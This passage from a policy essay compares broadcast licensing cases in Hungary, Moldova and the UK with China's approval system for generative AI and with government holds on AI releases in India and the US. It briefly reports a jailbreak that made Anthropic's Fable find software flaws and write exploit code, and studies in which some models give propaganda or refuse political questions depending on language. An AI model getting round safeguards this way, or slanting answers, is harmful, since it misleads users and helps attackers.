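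Five years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), in *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations*, found both decisions disproportionate. The lapses were minor and formal, and Klubrádió had already corrected them. The council had also taken far longer than the six weeks allowed to decide on renewal. The judges also held that Hungary had infringed freedom of expression. They could rule against Hungary without proving what the council's members had wanted, because they asked whether the penalty fitted the fault. Motives are much harder to prove when officials keep quiet about them than they were with Chávez.

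The judgment did not put Klubrádió back on FM. Hungary changed its government and its media law in 2026, and in October the Media Council's new chairman, Gábor Polyák, apologised to the station (Molnár 2026, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*). But he says he cannot give it a frequency as compensation. The council plans a tender in early 2027, and the winner should start broadcasting in the middle of the year (Ancsy 2026, *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*). Klubrádió's president argues that if anyone else wins, Hungary will not have carried out the judgment (Budai 2026, *Bocsánatot kért a Médiatanács a Klubrádiótól, pályázatot ígér*).

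### Germany's distance from the state

In Germany, 14 state media authorities license private broadcasters. The authorities receive just under 2% of the household broadcasting charge, so they do not depend on a minister's annual budget. Each is supervised by either a council representing churches, unions, employers and other groups or a panel of experts. The idea that broadcasting must be independent of the state goes back to a ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court (1961) that stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's federal government from running its own television company.

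Politicians still gained influence over public broadcasting. In 2009 the conservative majority on the administrative council of ZDF, a German national public broadcaster, refused to extend the contract of its chief editor, Nikolaus Brender (Observacom). Two states challenged ZDF's governing rules in the Constitutional Court. Politicians and people close to the state made up 44% of ZDF's governing bodies, according to The Local's *Court* (2014).

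The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) limited state representatives to a third of council seats and barred governments from controlling who fills the rest. A united bloc with 44% of the votes can stop any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, but a bloc with exactly a third cannot. The limit on choosing the other members matters just as much, because a government that picks the church or union representatives can control a council without holding many seats. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he wanted almost no state representatives.

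The ruling is a model for designing a regulator, but it is not evidence that German licensing works better, because ZDF needs no licence. Independent regulators also make mistakes. The KEK exceeded its powers when it blocked Springer's takeover in 2006, but a court only established this six years later.

### Ofcom and RT

Britain's Ofcom is closer to the government than the German authorities are. Ministers appoint its chair and other non-executive board members for fixed terms, but the board decides on licences itself. In 2021 an interview panel rejected the ministers' preferred candidate for chair, Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*. The government restarted the competition, but Dacre eventually withdrew.

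Ofcom's most prominent licence revocation was that of RT, a Russian state-funded news channel. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into whether RT's coverage broke the due impartiality rules. On 8 March it told RT that it was inclined to revoke its licences, and ten days later it did. Ofcom's *Notice of a decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* gives the reasons. RT had broken the impartiality rules seven times in 2018, for which Ofcom fined it £200,000. A new Russian law threatened up to 15 years in prison for "false" reports about the army. Ofcom concluded that a channel that depended on the Russian state could not cover the war impartially, and was therefore not "fit and proper" to hold a licence.

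Ofcom revoked the licences before finishing any of the 29 investigations, and it had found no breach by RT for almost four years. RT said the timetable was too short and that it had no access to British lawyers. It also called Ofcom a tool of the British government, according to AEJ UK's *UK's Ofcom revokes RT licence* (2022). The culture secretary had written to Ofcom about RT just before the invasion. Ofcom later found breaches in all 29 cases, which supports its prediction, though Ofcom made both judgements itself. The revocation had little immediate effect on viewers, because EU sanctions on RT's suppliers had already taken the channel off British television.

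The RT case is weak evidence of how Ofcom would treat a domestic critic of the government. GB News, which has kept its licence through repeated disputes over impartiality, is better evidence. The RT case is relevant to foreign chatbots, though, because a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose home country punishes accurate answers on certain subjects.

### NIT and the enforcement of balance

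Moldova closed NIT, an opposition television channel, and won in court. NIT was one of five channels with national coverage, and about a quarter of viewers watched it. It supported the Communists, who lost power in 2009 and became the only opposition party in parliament. Between March 2009 and June 2011 the regulator penalised NIT 11 times under a 2006 law that required balanced news. The penalties rose from warnings to small fines, bans on advertising and a five-day suspension. Moldovan courts overturned three of them on procedural grounds.

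In spring 2012 the regulator monitored the news on all five channels for five days, using a method it had developed with European experts. NIT spent 92 minutes on the governing parties, all but eight seconds of it negative, and 41 minutes on the Communists, of which 44 seconds were negative. In its bulletins, NIT called the country's leaders "criminals" and "bandits" and gave them no chance to answer. The regulator revoked NIT's licence by seven votes to one, and the dissenting member said the others were silently following political instructions.

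A decade later, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the revocation in *Case of NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022). According to Law and Pluralism, a research project in Milan, the judges first asked whether Moldova's rules requiring balance were acceptable in themselves, then whether the regulator had good enough reasons for applying them to NIT in this way.

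Moldova did well on the first question because Council of Europe experts had helped to draft the law. On the second, the judges found no political motive, and several facts support that finding. Six of the regulator's nine members took office before the change of government. The regulator had penalised other channels under the same rule and dismissed several complaints against NIT. It objected mainly to one-sided news bulletins, and one member pointed out that NIT could criticise the government as much as it liked in its other programmes. The court also noted that NIT could use other means of broadcasting and reapply for a licence after a year. Venezuela would have done badly on the same questions, because its president announced the result before the regulator had answered RCTV's application.

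Three of the 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights dissented. They called revocation "a form of prior restraint". They argued that a broadcaster should be able to get a prompt court review and ask for a stay before it goes off the air, unless it seriously threatens something like national security. NIT asked for a stay the day after the decision. A Moldovan court refused three days later, partly because a stay would have risked prejudging the case. The dissenters also thought the majority had ignored how far broadcasting had changed in twenty years.

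Both criticisms are persuasive. Even if the regulator acted honestly, the revocation removed the main national channel that favoured the opposition. In the same monitoring, the public channel, Moldova 1, gave much more time to the governing parties and received a warning. The majority admitted that the policy was "rather strict" but defended it by pointing to the small number of national frequencies at the time, in a passage quoted by Media Azi. A regulator could not use that defence for a chatbot licence.

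### Which safeguards made a difference

| Case | Who chose the decision-makers | Their terms | Earlier penalties | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCTV | The president | Removable by the president | None shown for the coup | Appeal undecided after seven years |
| ABS-CBN | Voters, who elect Congress | Three years | No graduated system | Dismissed as moot after three months |
| Klubrádió | Parliament, by two-thirds | Nine years | Fines | Refusal upheld before closure, condemned by the EU court five years later |
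| NIT | Parliament, with nominations from civil society | Six years, staggered | 11 in 27 months | Stay refused in three days, Strasbourg ruling after ten years |
| RT | Ministers | Fixed and renewable | £200,000 fine | Available after revocation |

The authorities published reasons in all five cases, so publishing reasons did not by itself protect anyone. It did let later judges test those reasons, as when the Inter-American Court compared Venezuela's stated aim with Chávez's speeches. A court has less to examine when a regulator gives no reasons. Armenia refused the station A1+ a licence seven times. According to A1+, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2008 that the refusals were unlawful because the regulator did not have to explain its choices. The station lost another tender in 2010.

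Fixed terms protect whoever already holds the job. In Moldova, they kept in office members who had joined before the new government took power, which is good evidence that the government did not simply control the regulator. In Hungary, nine-year terms protected a council that one party had chosen. Staggered terms are safer because a party has to win several elections before it can fill every seat.

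Graduated penalties helped persuade the European Court of Human Rights that Moldova had acted fairly, but NIT's viewers still lost their channel, as Klubrádió's listeners in Hungary lost their station. Penalties have to be proportionate to the fault as well as increase in steps. Hungary also had fines, but Klubrádió lost its frequency over two late or faulty reports.

No appeal kept a broadcaster on the air, even though the Budapest court ruled before Klubrádió closed and the Moldovan court answered within days. An automatic stay would have changed more than faster rulings. ABC's licences remained in force during the FCC's review, so its viewers could keep watching.

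The clearest pattern is in how regulators are appointed. Politicians made the decision themselves in Venezuela and the Philippines, and one party could choose the regulator in Hungary. But five cases cannot establish a cause, especially when they include only broadcasters that lost their licences. A fair test would also count critical broadcasters that kept their licences under politically controlled regulators. The countries' courts also differ in independence, and a government that tolerates criticism is more likely to set up an independent regulator. Klubrádió's best chance of returning came only after voters had replaced the government.

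RCTV, ABS-CBN and Klubrádió kept part of their audience by moving to cable, satellite or the internet, where they did not need the frequency they had lost. A chatbot licence would cover service over the internet itself, so a company that lost its licence would have no other lawful way to reach its users.

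## China's approval system for AI services that can shape opinion

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get state clearance for chatbots and any other generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The provider must assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. The assessment examines what a chatbot says but does not measure whether it changes users' opinions.

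### From forums to chatbots

The phrase comes from provisions that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The provisions define it mainly by listing functions, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video and live streaming. A catch-all clause adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to do something specific. Operators had to assess such a service at launch and send the report to the regulator and the police. They had to repeat the assessment if a sharp rise in users, or a new technology, greatly increased the service's influence over opinion.

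These provisions were about places where citizens talk to one another and might organise. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms used the same phrase to impose a second duty. At that stage, a company whose algorithm served such a platform could launch the service first, but it had to file a description of the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires both the security assessment and the algorithm filing for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. The April 2023 draft had required them for every generative AI service offered to the public. As written, the narrower scope was a real concession, since a private conversation with a chatbot gives the user no audience and no crowd to join.

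In practice the CAC reads the phrase very broadly. *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经, links to a report that Apple Intelligence has completed filing for use on tablets and laptops. Apple's assistant mostly rewrites messages, summarises notifications and edits pictures, so it seems to have little capacity to mobilise society. There is no score or number of users below which a general AI service is exempt.

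Although the process is called "filing", it works as a licence rather than a notification, because a Chinese company that gets no response cannot go ahead. The company must display a filing number in its product, and app stores check for one. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the firm had failed at its first attempt without a clear explanation and had passed months later after some guesswork.

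The system also fits more easily into China's existing law than it would into a democracy's. In July 2026 the CAC consulted on a revision of China's general internet rules, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The draft bans running an internet information service without official approval and keeps separate permits for fields such as news, publishing and religion. Chinese officials don't have to explain why a chatbot differs from a newspaper, as an American advocate of chatbot licences does, because newspapers in China need permission too.

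### What an applicant has to pass

A company applies through the cyberspace office of its province. The national standard that supports the process took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). According to the introduction, the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

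The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets.
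- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

Checks begin before training. The company must sample each data source, such as a website, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning content that contains any risk from the first four groups. The company then samples what it has collected, applies the same limit, and filters everything that remains. It must mix any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio.

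For its tests, the company next needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates every month. The questions test for all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model declines to answer. One contains questions it must refuse, covering the core-values and discrimination risks. The other contains questions it must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

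| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
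| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

After launch, providers must employ staff to monitor the service, watch for forbidden input and suspend users who enter it repeatedly. They must also assess the model again after an important update. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete hard and release new models quickly.

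### Filing, registration and the number of services

A company that builds a product directly on a model that has already passed, usually through a paid API, only needs to register the product with its local office. It relies on the model developer's assessment. Like the developer, it must tell users which model the product uses and give the model's number.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed full filing and 435 products had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals reached 988 and 598 by 30 June 2026, according to regulator figures reported in 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts them at 1,245 and 955 on 31 October. In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 products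 registered.

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. Registration, the lighter procedure, seems to spare small companies the full assessment as intended, although it makes them dependent on a supplier that has passed it. Filing has also become faster. In Beijing, 216 models had completed it by February, when officials said that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

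China has approved more than 1,200 services, which is evidence that licensing need not limit a market to a handful of firms. The required tests help keep the market open because running a few thousand questions costs little. But the CAC's notices list only the approved services. Without knowing how many others failed or gave up, nobody outside the agency can say how selective it is.

China also avoids one of the worst problems for a persuasion licence by applying the duty to services offered to the public rather than to models. A developer can publish an open-weight model without going through the procedure, but anyone who offers it to the Chinese public must complete it. Chinese companies have become the leading suppliers of open-weight models under this system.

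### The 2026 enforcement campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. The regulator's account of the first phase, published by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网) as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists failure to file or register first among the targets. The others included weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and "data poisoning", which means planting corrupt material for models to learn from. By early July, regulators had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, removed over six million pieces of content and withdrawn nine open-source datasets. Huawei had also added a filing check to its app store.

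The 14,000 products are more than six times the number that had filed or registered by October. The CAC gave no breakdown, and the figure covers every kind of violation, so it is not a count of unlicensed chatbots. The total still shows that the authorities enforce the system against products as well as posts.

The second phase targeted what people make with AI. By September, the authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake footage of disasters, AI presenters that used false claims to sell goods to elderly people, cloned faces and voices of public figures, and violent cartoons for children. The authorities also punished accounts that used AI to give classic novels such as *Journey to the West* absurd plots.

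The most serious threat to an approved company is losing its service. The 2023 draft included fines and the power to end a service permanently. The final measures dropped both, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials start with warnings and orders to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. Other Chinese laws still provide for fines and closure.

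### Extra rules for AI companions

Chinese regulators came closer to addressing manipulation in their rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a chatbot that comforts lonely people. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and education. Most conversations about politics with an ordinary assistant therefore fall outside them.

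Providers may not design a companion to control users' psychology or to replace their social lives. They may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or flatter them into dependence. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes the law professor Chen Liang, who expects the rules to discourage companies from making their products as engrossing as possible.

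The final text requires a provider to submit a safety assessment when it launches or significantly changes a companion service, and also when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly figure is about one in 14,000 of China's population, compared with one in ten of the EU's population for its rules on very large platforms. For a lawful service, reaching the threshold only adds another review, because the provider will already have submitted an assessment at launch, so millions of users don't have to go without the service while officials decide.

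The assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they stay, how the service handles people in crisis, and how it protects children and the elderly. The rules forbid manipulation, but the assessment does not test whether the companion manipulates anyone. Fines run from about $1,500 to $15,000, or up to $30,000 if someone's life or health suffers. These amounts are trivial for a large company, which would lose far more if it were ordered to stop the service.

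### How Chinese models answer political questions

Three studies have measured how models from Chinese companies handle political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. Refusal is an imperfect sign of censorship, because some models declined when they lacked information about the person. The effect of the question's language varied by model. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

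*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested models on requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign country. Since the political activity was the same, general caution about politics cannot explain the difference.

The same study tested whether Chinese models are unusually likely to refuse political requests in general, using 58 pairs of prompts matched for severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for others, but this result was not statistically significant. The evidence that these models protect China as a subject is therefore stronger than the evidence that they avoid politics in general.

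Counting refusals misses answers that are fluent but slanted. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models, each given 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. The models behaved in four different ways. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly gave propaganda, while a GLM model from the company Zhipu was mostly factual.

In this study, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 prompts accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. Chinese models refused even the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the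 wording became more provocative, as a filter for dangerous requests would.

None of this proves that the approval system caused the pattern. Chinese text on the internet has already been censored, so a model trained on it would absorb some of the official view without any instruction. Other laws also give companies reason to censor their models. The refusals are harder to explain by training text alone. A model shaped only by censored text would repeat it or make mistakes, and GLM-Z1 stated the facts when someone asked in English. Comparing the same model before and after filing would provide much better evidence.

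The results also don't fit well with the standard, which requires test questions in every language a service supports. Accurate English answers about Tiananmen should therefore count against a model as much as Chinese ones. Perhaps officials care less about English because few Chinese users would choose it. Or the researchers may have tested versions that differ from the approved products, which can add keyword filters to the model.

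### Fraud, children and politics

Officials present the system as protection against fraud, harm to minors and false information, and much of what it does fits that description. None of the seven kinds of case the CAC published in September concerned criticism of the government. Fake disaster footage can cause panic, and few people in any country would object to stopping it. Most of the 31 risks in the standard, including privacy, defamation and discrimination, would be familiar to a European regulator.

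But the CAC chose which cases to publish, and the pass marks tell more about its priorities. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subverting the state, harming the national interest or image, and undermining unity and stability. Imagine a chatbot that gave a forbidden answer to every question on those three and behaved perfectly otherwise. If the company's question banks contained only the minimum number for each of the three, its scores would be:

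acceptable answers = 1 − (3 × 50 ÷ 2,000) = 92.5%

refusals of forbidden questions = 1 − (3 × 20 ÷ 500) = 88%

The chatbot would pass the general answer test, which requires 90%, but fail the refusal test, which requires 95%. A chatbot that leaked private information whenever it could might pass both, because the refusal question bank doesn't cover privacy. Real question banks may be larger, and officials can run their own tests, but the standard allows far fewer political failures than privacy failures.

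A model must also answer a bank of questions. It cannot decline to discuss China's political system, and its answer may not harm the national image, so in practice it has to say something officials accept. These rules are consistent with the propaganda the researchers found in Qwen and DeepSeek. They fit the refusals less well, because under the standard, models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out forbidden content, and a neutral question about 1989 is neither. But companies write their own question banks, and they evidently prefer to refuse too much on that subject.

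Fraud and harm to children also don't need a trigger based on public opinion. A chatbot that talks one pensioner out of her savings has no effect on public opinion, and ordinary consumer law can deal with it. The trigger's wording fits false reports of a disaster, which can send crowds into the street, but it fits organised dissent just as well. The 2018 provisions were written for forums and messaging groups. The protective aims are probably sincere, but they don't explain why lawmakers chose this trigger.

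### A trigger without a measure of influence

Chinese law uses a service's functions, and in a few cases its number of users, to determine whether it might influence opinion. It has no equivalent of the persuasion scores that AI companies have tried to turn into thresholds. The closest is a set of ethics review rules from March 2026. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), outside experts must re-examine three kinds of high-risk project, including models able to "guide social consciousness". This criterion is based on a model's ability, but a company can skip the second examination if it has already filed the model through a process that included an ethics review.

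The filing rules apply to services that can influence public opinion, but the review tests the content of a service's output, regardless of how persuasive it is. A chatbot that recited the death toll of a famine could fail even if it never changed a reader's mind, while a very persuasive one that argued for government policy would pass.

Content is much easier to test than persuasion. Suppose a model's true rate of acceptable answers is two percentage points above or below the 90% pass mark. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions will correctly pass or fail the model at least 97% of the time, provided the graders agree on what is acceptable. Detecting a two-point difference in persuasion would require a trial with thousands of participants. The CAC had to decide on 133 filings in two months, so it could not have run such trials.

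A democratic agency would also be tempted to judge chatbots by their answers. If a law required it to license chatbots because they influence opinion, it would need something to check before the deadline, and reading the answers is the easiest option. American courts would stop it from grading answers for loyalty to the state, and China's record cannot show how an agency supervised by such courts would behave. But even a softer test, such as a score for political balance, would have officials grading political answers. Lawmakers could avoid this only by stating in the law what the agency may examine, because a licensing criterion as vague as "public opinion attributes" leaves that choice to the officials.

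## Government control over AI releases in the United States and India

India in 2024 and the United States in 2026 told companies to get permission before offering certain AI models, although neither country's legislature had passed a licensing law for AI. The Indian government acted days after a chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the prime minister, and dropped the demand two weeks later. The American government cited security reasons and has kept its rules for later models secret.

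### India's permission advisory

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal code. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on political subjects.

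On 1 March, about a week later, the ministry sent platforms an advisory. Companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and ensure that their systems showed no bias and did not threaten the electoral process. Voting in the general election began seven weeks later.

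The advisory's official purpose was to protect users from untested products. It built on a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes. Chandrasekhar called the permission process an insurance policy for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them. Developers might have had to demonstrate their product or stress-test it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*.

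Critics connected India's AI advisory to politics. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) described it as part of tighter scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the election, and Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called it a "rushed foray into AI regulation". The Indian law firm JSA also traced it to the Gemini dispute, in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The timing and the minister's public complaint about Gemini's answer support the critics. But the ministry had worried about deepfakes for months, so the dispute probably hastened the advisory and was not its only cause.

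The wording would have given officials wide discretion, because every chatbot makes mistakes and is therefore unreliable to some degree, and the advisory set no test of reliability that a company could pass.

Start-ups protested, and on 15 March the ministry sent eight large platforms a revised advisory that kept the labels but dropped the need for permission. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) interprets the withdrawal as a sign of agility. The demand was easy to withdraw partly because it had little legal force. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules in India.

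A demand without legal force can still influence a company that wants good relations with the government. On 12 March, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering many questions about the Indian election. The advisory may not have influenced this decision, because Google had announced a similar policy for elections worldwide the previous December.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required officials to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

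Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The relevant section of the order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not mention persuasion, elections or political content.

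### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch and received its approval.

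Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He used export controls, which require permission to send sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

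Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against diverting products to foreign military intelligence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter did not explain why these two models posed such a risk.

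The specific worry turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from hackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

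The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators and computing power for its research.

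Lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. Harvard Law Review noted that the military-intelligence regulation covers a defined set of countries, while the order applied to foreigners from any country. An exception for software that is already widely available might also have protected Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

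It is harder to establish whether security was the only motive. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In August a federal judge found that label and related actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling did not cover the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the government was making a safety decision or trying to crush a company it disliked.

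Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back a model on similar grounds, which makes it less likely that the government was simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Neither dispute concerned what a chatbot said about politics.

### The first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models widely on 26 June. At the US government's request, it limited them to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials approved customers case by case so that intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile governments and criminals got access.

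OpenAI cooperated but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, news outlets reported that the government had cleared a wide release.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

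On 30 October the US government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI systems before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that include national security, and warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage".

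Even without the documents, the index indicates that officials were still approving customers more than two months after the wide release of GPT-5.6. It lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The index does not show that officials refused anyone or imposed conditions on a model's output.

It is easy to justify keeping secret how a model might help hackers, but harder to justify withholding the legal authority for the framework. A company cannot tell whether it may refuse unless it knows which law the government would rely on.

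### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that after the order against Anthropic, other developers had reason to treat a government request as a command. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day OpenAI limited its release, reached the same conclusion.

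The argument is strongest for Fable and Mythos. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access without a "licence", the word used in the letter. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI apparently broke no law by planning a wide release and could have gone ahead if officials had not replied. But OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence that the request was voluntary, because the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. Anthropic had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

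Like an ordinary licensing system, this one has a ground for controlling releases (security) and a sanction, in this case a severe one (export controls). But its trigger is classified, its conditions are unpublished, and it has no known procedure for renewal or appeal.

### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

An American official has also threatened chatbot companies over a political opinion. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had ranked the five most recent presidents by their records on antisemitism. According to his office's statement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, three of the four chatbots put Trump last. Bailey thought this contradicted the historical record, citing the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states and Trump's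 decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem.

He relied on a state law against deceptive business practices, reasoning that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral. He demanded all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs, and an explanation of whether they coached their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently. He also warned that they might lose the federal protection from liability that platforms have for other people's content.

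No record can prove which president was worst on antisemitism, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to foreign policy, rhetoric and a president's associates, though a company that lies about how it trained its model may well deceive consumers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasted Bailey's letters with subpoenas from the Republican congressman Jim Jordan, who was investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed AI companies to censor speech. According to the article, Bailey was complaining that the companies did not censor their models enough.

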